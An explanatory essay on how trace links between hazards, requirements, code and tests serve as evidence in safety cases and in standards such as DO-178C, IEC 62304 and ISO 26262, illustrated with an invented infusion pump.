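# Traceability as evidence in the assurance of safety-critical software

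## What is traceability, and what is a safety case?

In software engineering, traceability is the ability to follow recorded links between the things a project produces. A requirement can be traced forward to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and back to the reason for the requirement. Many software projects keep such records loosely or not at all. Makers of flight controls, car brakes and medical devices keep them because regulators and customers insist, and because the makers have to show, before anyone uses the product, that it is safe enough.

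A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The evidence often includes trace records, but a project can have traceability without a safety case, or the reverse. Civil aircraft software, for example, has extensive traceability but usually no explicit safety case.

### Hazards and safety-critical software

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. The definition in NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) includes conditions both inside and outside the system. For example, a bubble of air moving down a drip line towards a patient is a hazard, and the harm occurs if the air reaches the bloodstream and blocks it.

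Software can cause harm only through what it controls or fails to control. NASA therefore classes software as safety-critical if it does at least one of five things: causes or contributes to a hazardous condition; controls or mitigates one; controls safety-critical functions; limits the damage after something has gone wrong; or detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and corrects it. A program that only watches for danger qualifies, as does one that drives a motor. The classification must also trace back to a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

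### From a hazard to a test

An invented, much simplified infusion pump illustrates the other terms. The pump is a bedside machine whose motor squeezes a plastic tube to push fluid from a bag into a patient's vein. If the bag runs dry, air can enter the tube, and the motor will push the air along as it does the fluid. The engineers record this as hazard H-1: the pump may push air into the patient's vein.

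A sensor on the tube can detect bubbles, so the engineers address the hazard with a requirement. A requirement states what a system, or some part of it, must do, and a good one is precise enough to check. SYS-1 requires pumping to stop when air is detected. It is a system requirement because the sensor, electronics, motor and software must work together to meet it.

The software's part is written as separate requirements. When the sensor signals air, the software must command the motor to stop within half a second (SW-1). It must then keep the motor stopped until a nurse acknowledges the alarm (SW-2). Without SW-2, a bubble could drift past the sensor, clearing the signal, and the pump would restart with the air now on the patient's side. A designer assigns both requirements to a component called the air monitor (D-1), which reads the sensor on a fixed cycle and can override the motor controller.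 A programmer writes the function `stop_on_air()`. A tester writes T-1, which feeds in a false air signal, times the stop, removes the signal and checks that the motor stays off until someone acknowledges the alarm.

Each of these items is an artifact, meaning any recorded product of development that a team can link to another. A trace link is a recorded association between two artifacts. The terms come from the traceability research community. *Traceability Fundamentals*, by Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, defines trace, trace artifact and trace link, and includes a glossary that members of the community endorsed.

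Here are the pump's links as a trace matrix, a table that shows which artifacts of one kind connect to which artifacts of another.

| From | To | What the link records |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: the pump may push air into a vein | SYS-1: pumping must stop when air is detected | The requirement exists to control this hazard |
| SYS-1 | SW-1: stop within half a second; SW-2: stay stopped until acknowledged | The software's share of the system requirement |
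| SW-1, SW-2 | D-1: air monitor | The component responsible |
| D-1 | `stop_on_air()` | The code that implements the component |
| SW-1, SW-2 | T-1: false air signal | The test that checks the requirements |

Larger projects often use a grid instead, with requirements down one side, tests along the top and a mark wherever the two connect. Either way, the matrix lets a reader assemble a trace path, a chain of links that connects two kinds of artifact directly or through others. The path from H-1 to `stop_on_air()` has four links. The path from H-1 to T-1 has three, because the test links to the software requirements and not to the function. The tester works from what the software is supposed to do, because a test written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does.

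Every row also records somebody's judgment. The fourth records that an engineer considered `stop_on_air()` to be the implementation of D-1. Engineers say that a function satisfies a design item when it does what the item requires. The link is a claim that `stop_on_air()` satisfies D-1, but it does not prove that it does.

### Tracing forwards and backwards

The usual definition of requirements traceability comes from Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein's 1994 paper, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*. They defined it as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards. That life includes the requirement's origins, specification, development, deployment and use, and the rounds of refinement that follow. The paper grew out of an extensive study with industrial practitioners. Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Grand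 Challenges of Traceability*, count it among the works that defined the problem for later research.

Later definitions specify what the "life" of a requirement includes. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) uses one from the field's Center of Excellence for Software and Systems Traceability, which is the most useful for safety work because it explicitly names hazards. By this definition, a team should be able to link a requirement back to its sources, such as stakeholders' reasons, hazards and regulations, and forward to design, code and test cases. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a wider definition that doesn't center on requirements. It covers links between any two uniquely identifiable artifacts, the upkeep of those links over time, and their use to answer questions about the product and how people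 built it. Artifacts have labels like SW-2 because a link needs a stable identifier at each end.

The two directions catch different mistakes. Someone tracing forwards starts from a requirement and looks for what should follow from it, so they would notice if SW-2 led to no test. Someone tracing backwards starts from the code and asks why it is there. Suppose the pump's source files also contained a function `purge_line()` that runs the motor at full speed to clear the tube, and that no design element or requirement led to it. Someone tracing forwards from H-1 would never find this function, even though it could push air into a patient.

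NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, calls elements of this kind "orphans". The project team and the assurance staff have to discuss each orphan and decide whether the product needs it. If it does, they add the missing requirement. The entry also describes a single matrix for tracing in both directions. The team fills in the columns from left to right as the work proceeds, starting with requirements, then high-level design, low-level design and so on. Reading right from any cell gives the forward trace, and reading left gives the backward trace. A requirement can lead to several design elements, and a design element can serve several requirements.

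Some requirements have no parent for good reason. If the pump's designers put the air monitor on its own processor, they will need rules for the messages between the two processors, and SYS-1 contains nothing about messages. Engineers call such a rule a derived requirement. It arises during design and traces to nothing above it, so someone has to justify it and check separately whether it affects safety.

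Links also help when something changes. If a clinician persuades the team that half a second is too long, the team can use the matrix to trace SW-1 to the design element, the function and the test it must recheck. Engineers call this change impact analysis.

### The safety case

The matrix records that SYS-1 exists because of H-1, but it has no place to explain why stopping the motor is enough to protect the patient. A safety case gives that explanation.

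*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on buying equipment safely, quotes a well-known definition from the UK defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for a pump on a hospital ward therefore gives no assurance that the same pump is safe in a helicopter.

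A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims are statements that can be true or false, such as "the software stops the motor in time". Evidence is the material that bears on them, such as test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claims. A document of this kind is called an assurance case, whatever property it deals with, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. No single format is universally accepted, according to *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

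Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A goal is a claim. A solution is a reference to an item of evidence. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. Context fixes the scope within which a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. Two kinds of arrow join the symbols, one for support and one for context. On paper the shapes are rectangles, circles and parallelograms; in words, a small piece of the pump's safety case might look like this:

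- Goal G1: The pump is acceptably safe with respect to air entering the patient's vein.
  - in the context of C1: use by trained staff on a hospital ward
  - supported by strategy S1: argument by detecting the air and stopping the motor
    - in the context of assumption A1: air can reach the vein only by passing the sensor
    - supported by goal G2: the sensor detects every bubble large enough to cause injury
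      - supported by solution Sn1: bench-test report for the sensor
    - supported by goal G3: the software stops the motor in time and keeps it stopped
      - supported by solution Sn2: results of test T-1
      - supported by solution Sn3: trace matrix from H-1 to T-1

Each level below the top gives reasons to believe the level above it. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. The trace matrix is a single item of evidence at the bottom, and its exact contribution is less obvious than its place in the diagram suggests.

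Assumption A1 may be the most valuable line. A nurse reading it might object that staff often join a second drip to the tube below the pump, where air could enter without passing the sensor. The five rows of the matrix would not have prompted that objection. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group considers this kind of better understanding and debate among developers, assessors and certifiers to be the main benefit of GSN. It also warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true.

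A safety case can also deteriorate over time. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises teams to keep it up to date for the whole life of the system and to use it for real decisions, such as whether to deploy, change or retire the system. A team that treats it purely as a deliverable risks what the group calls a "box-ticking" safety culture.

### Where a safety case is required, and where compliance takes its place

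The policy in ASEMS Online's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires the UK Ministry of Defence's delivery teams to "establish and maintain" safety cases through the life of a product, system or service. The Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current first part of Def Stan 00-056, applies to contractors when their contract invokes it. The contractor supplies the argument and evidence, but only an accountable person can judge whether the remaining risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

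Car makers face a similar demand. *An implementation of GSN community standard* (Matsuno and Yamamoto, 2013) lists ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, among the standards that mandate a safety case.

In civil avionics, by contrast, applicants usually get flight software approved by showing the aviation authority that the project has met the objectives of DO-178C, a standard that covers planning, requirements, design, code, testing and the trace links among them. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft determines how much harm a software failure could do. Applicants do not have to write an argument for why meeting the objectives makes the software safe. The people who drafted the standard settled that question in advance for every project, and left most of their reasoning implicit.

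A compliance regime gives everybody the same predictable checks, but these may not suit a product that differs from anything the drafters had in mind. A safety case can fit the product exactly, but it is written by the maker, who wants the product approved. Critics accuse assurance cases of bias, and the working group's guidance has a chapter on avoiding it. In practice the two approaches mix. Def Stan 00-056 lets a contractor work to another standard if it yields equivalent evidence for the safety argument and the contractor derives extra safety requirements to cover any shortfall.

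### Assurance levels

Rigor is expensive, so most of these standards set the amount required by how bad a failure would be. Each grade of rigor is called an assurance level. DO-178C has five, from Level A, for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, down to Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. The letters run the other way in IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, where the most serious class is C. The pump's air monitor probably belongs in that class.

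A higher grade generally means more checks, more independence between the people who build the software and those who check it, and more links to record. NASA requires links from design to code for software in Classes A to C but not in Class D. According to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, higher levels typically also require engineers to express requirements and behavior mathematically so that they can prove properties of the software. DO-178C, however, permits such methods at Level A without requiring them.

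The choice of level can be challenged like any other claim. An example in the GSN standard assigns SIL 4 to a machine's primary protection system and SIL 2 to its secondary one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group remarks that a reader could reasonably ask whether those levels suit the hazards, and that the author might then have to add a justification for them.

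## Why would links between documents count as evidence of safety?

The pump's safety case cites the trace matrix in support of goal G3, that the software stops the motor in time and keeps it stopped. But a matrix contains no measurements of a motor. It can support the goal only with the help of several premises, which engineers seldom write down:

- Every identified hazard has a requirement that controls it.
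- Code implements every requirement.
- No code lacks a requirement.
- A test checks every requirement.
- The team follows every change to whatever it affects.

If all five hold, the software does its part in controlling every identified hazard and contains nothing that nobody asked for.

Each premise has two parts. For the hazard premise, the team must show that every hazard is linked to at least one requirement, and that meeting the requirement would control the hazard. Anyone can check for the links by reading the matrix, and a simple program can do it faster. The second part is a question of satisfaction, and the links only show which requirements to examine for each hazard.

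| Premise | Links that support it in the pump | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every identified hazard has a requirement that controls it | H-1 to SYS-1, and SYS-1 to SW-1 and SW-2 | A safety analysis of whether stopping the motor prevents the harm, and whether half a second is fast enough |
| Code implements every requirement | SW-1 and SW-2 to D-1, and D-1 to `stop_on_air()` | Code review or analysis, and test results |
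| No code lacks a requirement | The same links, read backwards | A search for functions with no link, and a review of whether linked functions do anything extra |
| A test checks every requirement | SW-1 and SW-2 to T-1 | A review of whether T-1 exercises everything in the requirements, and a pass on the version for release |
| The team follows every change to whatever it affects | All of them, in both directions | Somebody's judgment about each affected item, and fresh test runs |

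The exercise already shows that SYS-1 has no test of its own. T-1 feeds the software a simulated signal, so nobody has yet tested a complete pump with a real bubble in its tube.

### Removing a link

Suppose the link from SW-2 to T-1 disappears. The premise about tests now fails for SW-2, and G3 loses half its support because the reader has no reason to believe that the software keeps the motor stopped. The claim that the software stops the motor in time is still supported, because SW-1 keeps its link. G2 is also still supported, because it rests on the sensor's bench test. But G1, the top claim, depends on the whole of G3, so it is no longer supported.

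The missing link doesn't change how safe the pump is. The tester may have forgotten to record the link, or nobody may have tested SW-2, and a reviewer can't tell which from the matrix. The reviewer can find out quickly by reading T-1.

It is worse if the link stays but a tester in a hurry shortens T-1 so that it ends once the motor has stopped. The matrix looks the same, but nobody is testing SW-2. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask about a missing link but can't learn much from one that is present.

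If the link from H-1 to SYS-1 is deleted, every test still passes, but the documents no longer connect the tests to the hazard of air in a vein. An engineer who later wanted to relax SYS-1, perhaps because false alarms were waking patients, would get no warning that it controls a hazard.

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) works through a change to a system of emergency-response drones. Safety analysts had drawn a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a dangerous event down into the faults that could cause it. One of these faults was that a drone might fly using outdated data about restricted airspace. A link connected this fault to a requirement that drones fetch the data when flying autonomously. The drones originally fetched it continuously, but in a new, more economical design they fetch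 it only when they plan a new flight path, and the developers replaced the code to match.

The links from requirement to design to code are complete before and after this change, but the data could now be as old as the flight path. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang propose a tool that follows the links from the changed design back up to the fault tree and the safety case, flags what it finds there and asks the developer to record a reason. A safety analyst then decides whether the change matters. The paper gives a worked example rather than a trial, so it shows how links can bring a question to the right person, but not how often that person answers correctly.

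### Indirect and direct evidence

*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), the report of a Dagstuhl seminar of safety engineers and traceability researchers, gives two reasons why guidelines prescribe links. Good links are indirect evidence of safety because they are a sign that the team followed good practice. Links also show more directly that the team explored specific hazards and designed the system to deal with them.

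The indirect reason depends on two inferences, from good links to a disciplined team and from a disciplined team to a safe product. The first inference works only if a careless team would struggle to produce the same links. Cleland-Huang's talk at the seminar casts doubt on this. Practitioners had told Cleland-Huang that teams often add traceability as an afterthought, mainly for compliance. A matrix assembled in the month before submission shows only that requirements and functions can be matched up afterwards, not that the requirements guided the programmers. It helps if a reviewer can see the date of each link, because links added as the code was written are harder to fake.

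Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) say in *DesCert* that the processes and objectives in many standards affect system safety only indirectly. The best support for inferring safety from discipline is historical. Holloway (2019) concedes in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that nobody has demonstrated in the abstract that aviation's current approaches are sufficient, but he points to their long and impressive record in practice. That record reflects the whole regime, including its tests, reviews and separate safety assessments, so it doesn't show how much the links contributed.

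Direct evidence is stronger than indirect evidence because it concerns a particular hazard in a particular product. A reviewer can follow the path from H-1 to T-1, open each artifact, and disagree with it. However, direct evidence covers only hazards that somebody identified, and some accidents would happen even with every link in place. It also requires links that a reader can understand, which regulators don't always receive.

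Links can serve as a sign of discipline or as evidence about hazards, and the two uses favor different traceability matrices. A team that wants to show discipline has reason to record as many links as it can, since one is about as good as another, but as evidence about hazards, a few complete paths matter a great deal and many other links add little. Cleland-Huang suggested that teams might do better to concentrate on connecting hazards, claims and the evidence for those claims. This would demonstrate that the product is safe and also that the process is sound.

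### The unstated argument in DO-178C

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to recover the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. Working at NASA's Langley Research Center under an agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they rewrote the whole standard as an assurance case. They kept its wording where they could, speculated as little as possible, and waited to judge the argument until they had written it all down.

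At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The premises are that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements given to software, and that the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. A satisfactory refinement is a more detailed version that still achieves the original's purpose.

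Traceability appears under both the premise about requirements and the premise about code. Three claims support the premise about requirements: the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, they are accurate and consistent, and they trace to the system requirements. Compliance and traceability are separate claims, so a team that has shown one still has to show the other. Under the premise about code, trace data is evidence alongside test cases and test results, and none of the three is enough alone.

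Low-level requirements enter at Level C. Holloway and Graydon put them into what they call a confidence argument, which concerns how far to trust the main argument. They also put everything that Level A adds to Level B there. On this reading, the extra layer of links between high-level requirements and code gives people more reason to believe an existing claim about what the software does, rather than supporting a new one.

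Holloway and Graydon mostly could not find the warrants, the explanations of why a set of premises is enough. For the three claims about requirements at Level D, the best they could write was that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D software, which only restates the rule. They had good reason not to invent a better warrant. When the committee behind the standard attempted a comprehensive rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed very little about why, and even less about why each objective belonged at a particular level.

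The main argument in the reconstruction uses claims about the software's correctness to conclude that it is safe. This is usually a bad inference, since software can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon judge it sound in civil aviation because a separate safety process, which DO-178C relies on to address hazards, feeds into the system requirements and examines every derived requirement. They warn that an industry where software developers write their own requirements would not be well served by adopting DO-178C alone.

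They also found that none of the standard's objectives directly requires a team to show that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete. A team could therefore trace every requirement it has written and still have left out a necessary one.

The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticized early versions of the reconstruction in detail, and nobody who commented at two public conferences strongly doubted that it was faithful. Holloway and Graydon don't claim theirs is the only possible version. They also found it hard to judge the supporting arguments in the abstract, because so much depends on the contents of a real project's documents.

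### Three properties in place of many objectives

If the reasons behind a standard are so hard to recover, one remedy is to have applicants supply the reasons themselves. Holloway (2015), in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, had already warned of the "grave dangers" of emphasizing evidence over argument. In December of that year an FAA workshop began work on what became the Overarching Properties, a set of three properties meant to be enough to justify approving a product for use on an aircraft. In paraphrase, they are:

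- Intent: the record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need, including needs that come from regulations and the safety assessment.
- Correctness: the product behaves as that record requires, under all foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

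The nurse who pointed out that staff join a second drip below the pump raised a problem of intent. A motor that took a full second to stop would be a failure of correctness. The function `purge_line()`, which has no requirement, falls under innocuity. Here the properties are more permissive than the premise that all code has a requirement, because they let the maker keep unrequested code after showing that it can do no harm. This helps a team that wants to reuse an existing component but needs only part of it.

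None of the three mentions trace links, but the links become relevant through a constraint on how an applicant may demonstrate correctness. A team that works in tiers, such as requirements, design and code, must define and follow a method for showing that the tiers are correct with respect to one another. In Holloway's example with five tiers, the team could show that each tier is correct with respect to the one above, and then explain why those four results make the bottom tier correct with respect to the top, an explanation that a trace path does not provide.

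The working group behind the properties first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has them. Case studies in 2018 showed that the criteria were deficient, so the group turned to explicit arguments. The group also assumes, without proof, that the three properties are sufficient. Its members challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and nobody had done so by 2019. This only weakly supports the assumption, because almost any serious flaw can count as a failure of intent. Intent covers everything the stakeholders need, and the hard part is showing that a real product has that property.

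*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists 14 case studies. In one, engineers retrospectively wrote the argument for a system that keeps drones inside a permitted area. In another, they compared the arguments that an aircraft's auxiliary power unit would need at Level A and at Level D. Daw and Holloway conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. However, Holloway helped create the properties, and several of the studies are demonstrators or retrospective exercises. The studies are better evidence that engineers can write such arguments than that regulators will accept them.

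### Assurance 2.0 and the treatment of doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, keep the familiar tree of claims and evidence but are much stricter about how lower claims must support upper ones. In ordinary practice, the lower claims in a safety case often make the upper claim likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower claims, if true, to guarantee the upper one wherever possible, because then "doubts have nowhere to hide".

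This usually means adding what they call a side claim. Suppose the pump's team argues that the pump is safe because the team has controlled H-1, H-2 and H-3. The conclusion follows only if there are no other hazards. The side claim that the list is complete needs its own evidence, which trace links can't supply because they start from hazards already on the list. Assumption A1, that air can reach the vein only by passing the sensor, would also become a side claim that needs support.

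They also change how an engineer weighs evidence. It isn't enough to ask whether the evidence fits the claim. The engineer should ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One of the measures they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

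We can illustrate this for a trace link with invented numbers. Suppose the claim is that the pump's software keeps the motor stopped. Suppose also that 95% of teams whose software does this have a link from SW-2 to a test, and that 90% of teams whose software doesn't do it have one too, because everybody fills in the matrix before submission. The link then has a weight of 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. A missing link has a weight of −0.05/0.15, or about −0.33, which is more than ten times as large in magnitude. If T-1 would pass 99% of the time when the software is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a pass has a weight of about 0.82.

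The link is stronger evidence if careless teams find it hard to produce. If only half of the teams with faulty software had one, its weight would rise to about 0.31. The link is also stronger evidence for a more modest claim, such as that somebody considered how to test SW-2. For most evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough grades, such as low, medium and high, to numbers. The benefit of weighing evidence this way is that people have to think about the opposite of the claim.

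The team also records defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail, and searches for them in the way that it searches for hazards. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or is about something else, as the shortened version of T-1 would. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a pump that restarted on a ward. The team must then show that each defeater is mistaken, or change the pump or the argument to remove it. Some doubts always remain, and the team must examine and consciously accept them. The case establishes its claim when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

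It is hard to know when to stop. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. The paper had to assume that the remaining doubt was minor, and it found no guidance from Bloomfield and Rushby on what threshold the evidence should meet. Counting doubts, or "defeaters", doesn't solve the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a scheme in which a team that has resolved nine of ten defeaters scores 9|10. But a team that looked less hard, found one defeater and resolved it would score a perfect 1|1.

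More elaborate calculations have done no better. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from all 12 by adjusting the proposers' own examples. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a case as a collection of evidence and ignoring the logic that connects it. A reviewer who judges a trace matrix by the percentage of cells filled makes the same mistake.

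### What evidence do developers offer?

Trace links are a small part of what regulators receive. Sunil Nair and colleagues reviewed 216 academic publications on safety evidence and sorted the evidence into 49 types. In *Evidence Management for Evolutionary Safety Assurance and Certification*, Nair gives test results, system specifications and the competence of personnel as examples. A programmer's competence is indirect evidence and would be hard to link to any one hazard. Nair found that the meaning of "evidence" was vague and varied between industries. As a result, a supplier may fail to record something the certifier later wants, and must then reconstruct it at considerable expense.

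Nair's group also surveyed 53 practitioners from 11 fields and 16 countries. The practitioners still did much of the work by hand when checking whether a body of evidence was complete or working out what a change had affected. Links should be most useful for these tasks. The survey is small and dates from 2013, so it is a poor guide to today's tools, but it suggests that many teams were putting effort into links without getting much help from them. Nair adds that suppliers tend to avoid modifying a certified system because a change can mean regenerating the whole body of evidence.

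### Should an explicit argument replace prescribed links?

Prescribed links are predictable, and they let a reviewer find a gap without first mastering the design. Daw and Holloway, who favor arguments for new technology, accept that checklists work well in mature fields, where people agree on both the objectives and how to meet them. Arguments are harder to judge, and Holloway admits that the standard ways of evaluating them are not foolproof and take training and experience.

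Regulators also worry about consistency. A joint task force of the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, wrote 20 criteria for deciding whether another standard could replace DO-178C. But the task force does not envisage authorities applying the criteria to individual products, because different assessors might reach different results (EASA and FAA, *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3*, 2024). A prescriptive standard doesn't entirely solve this problem. Holloway and Graydon mention anecdotal reports that assessors already differ under DO-178C, and suspect that the missing warrants are part of the cause.

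The best reason for an explicit argument is that unless someone has written down why a link is necessary, nobody can say when a team may safely leave it out or what could take its place. This matters most when techniques are changing. In a 2015 report for SRI International, Rushby argued that assurance cases can in principle adapt to new techniques faster than guidelines do.

Few of the proposals would abolish prescribed links. The Overarching Properties are currently intended as an additional route to approval, and an applicant could choose to demonstrate them by complying with DO-178C. For a pump much like its predecessors, a prescribed set of links plus a short argument about its hazards is probably the better choice. A team that wrote the full argument would still need the path from H-1 to T-1, because a reader could not check G3 without it. But the team could use the argument to explain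 why half a second is fast enough, and could stop maintaining any link that supported no claim.

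## What do the standards demand, and how do they differ?

The main standards for safety-critical software all require a team to trace its requirements, but they differ greatly in what the team must trace. LDRA's *Requirements are a lifelong commitment*, an article from a company that sells traceability tools, is roughly right to list DO-178C, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and IEC 62304 as standards that require tracing in both directions. However, DO-178C does not require a team to link code to anything at Level D. It also does not require trace data to refer to hazards at any level, whereas hazards are central to IEC 62304, the medical standard.

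The table compares eight documents, in the editions shown.

| Document | What must be linked | Direction | Effect of the assurance level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, civil aircraft (2011) | System requirements, high-level and low-level requirements, source code; requirements to test cases, procedures and results | Both | Level D: requirements and tests only. Levels C and B: down to source code. Level A: also a check on object code. Level E: nothing | An accepted way to meet airworthiness rules |
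| ISO 26262 parts 6 and 8, road vehicles (2018) | Each safety requirement to its source, to the lower requirement or design that realizes it, and to its verification | Both | Same rule at all four levels | Voluntary; enters through contracts |
| IEC 61508-3, general industrial (2010) | System safety requirements, software safety requirements, architecture, design, tests, and plans for validation and modification | Both, graded separately | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Voluntary; enters through contracts and regulators' expectations |
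| EN 50716, rail (2023) | Requirements to design, design to code, and both to tests and analyses | Both | In its predecessor: recommended at the lowest level, highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2, mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 | Contracts and railway approval |
| IEC 62304, medical devices (2006, amended 2015) | System requirements, software requirements, tests and risk controls; hazardous situations to software causes, controls and checks | Requirements back to their source; hazards forward to checks | The chain from hazardous situations applies to Classes B and C only | Voluntary, but the FDA recognizes it |
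| FDA premarket software guidance (2023) | Requirements, risk controls and tests; also the detailed design for riskier devices | Both | Two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced | Nonbinding, with binding rules behind it |
| SWE-052, NASA | Software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design, verifications and defects; design to code | Both | All six links in Classes A to C, three in Class D, three in Class F | Binding on NASA projects |
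| ECSS-E-ST-40C, European space (2009, revised 2025) | The customer's requirements, the supplier's specification, design, code and tests | Both | Tailored to criticality categories A to D | Contract |

### Who has to comply?

Few of these documents are themselves law. In aviation, the airworthiness regulations are the law, and the authorities accept DO-178C as one way to meet them. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular, is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses to use it must follow it in every applicable respect. The applicant must then satisfy all the objectives for the software's level, submit certain documents, and provide any others the FAA requests, which can include the trace data.

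EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) gives the same standing to ED-12C, the European equivalent of DO-178C. An applicant may propose another method, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product. An applicant has little reason to take on that extra work unless ED-12C suits the product badly.

The FDA calls its premarket guidance nonbinding too, but its quality system regulation is binding. Since February 2026, that regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device makers. ISO 13485 requires a maker to plan how it will trace design outputs back to design inputs. The idea is much older. Leffingwell and Widrig, in *The Role of Requirements Traceability in System Development*, cite FDA rules and guidance from 1996 and attribute such mandates to safety data showing that projects often overlook requirements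 and that small changes can cause significant safety problems.

Car makers follow ISO 26262 mainly because they and their suppliers write it into contracts. US law does not require it, but a maker defending itself after an accident might struggle to justify ignoring the industry's own standard. For train control and signaling, the European Union's technical rules have listed EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716, among the standards that certification must use. ECSS-E-ST-40C applies when a customer such as the European Space Agency puts it into a contract, and the customer can tailor it. SWE-052, an internal NASA rule, makes project managers responsible for traceability links.

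### How DO-178C's demands grow from Level D to Level A

DO-178C grades its demands most clearly. A separate safety assessment assigns software Level D if a failure would have minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, Level C if the effects would be major, Level B if hazardous and Level A if catastrophic. Level D has 26 objectives, Level C 62, Level B 69 and Level A 71. Most of the increase in both objectives and required links comes between Levels D and C.

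The infusion pump's artifacts can illustrate the steps, although the pump is not an aircraft system. At Level D, the team would trace the system requirement SYS-1 to the high-level requirements SW-1 and SW-2, which specify what the software must do, and trace those to the test T-1. The trace data would not have to include the air monitor D-1 or the function `stop_on_air()`. LDRA describes this as treating the software as a "black box".

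The standard requires more detail about tests than the pump's matrix gave, because it divides T-1 into a test case, a test procedure and test results. The case defines the inputs and expected behavior, the procedure gives the steps for running it, and the results record what happened. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, a guide to the changes from the previous edition, explains the purpose of each link. A reviewer can use the links from requirements to cases to check that the cases cover every requirement, the links from cases to procedures to check that the procedures carry out the cases in full, and the links from procedures to results to check that every procedure was run.

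This would help a reviewer catch the hurried tester's change to T-1, which ended the test once the motor stopped. If the tester shortened only the procedure, the reviewer could compare it with the test case and see that the acknowledgment step was missing. If the tester also shortened the case, the reviewer would have to compare the case with SW-2.

The previous edition, DO-178B, required teams to develop low-level requirements and source code at Level D, but almost none of its objectives for checking them applied. DO-178C removed this inconsistency by dropping the Level D objectives for developing them. According to Pothon, the main benefit is that a team can buy a component from a vendor that will not release its source code.

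The change created a new problem, because the archiving objectives still apply at Level D and a team can hardly regenerate its software without the source code. The committee explained in a companion document that Level D teams do not have to submit low-level requirements and source code as evidence but may still need to produce them. Pothon expected the topic to need further clarification.

At Level C, the links must reach the source code. The team must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. For SW-1, one might be to read the sensor every 20 milliseconds and stop the motor after three consecutive readings of air. The team traces SW-1 to this requirement, and this requirement to `stop_on_air()`, in both directions.

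According to the clause LDRA quotes, the links to code are meant to let a reviewer verify that the code implements the low-level requirements completely and that "no source code implements an undocumented function". These two checks match two of the premises behind the pump's matrix. Reviewers of Level D trace data could miss `purge_line()`, which has no requirement, but at Level C they should find it.

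Compliance and traceability are separate objectives for low-level requirements, as they are for high-level ones. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* describes what the company's development tools can contribute. It places tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones outside the tools' scope, along with nearly all the work of showing that the low-level requirements comply.

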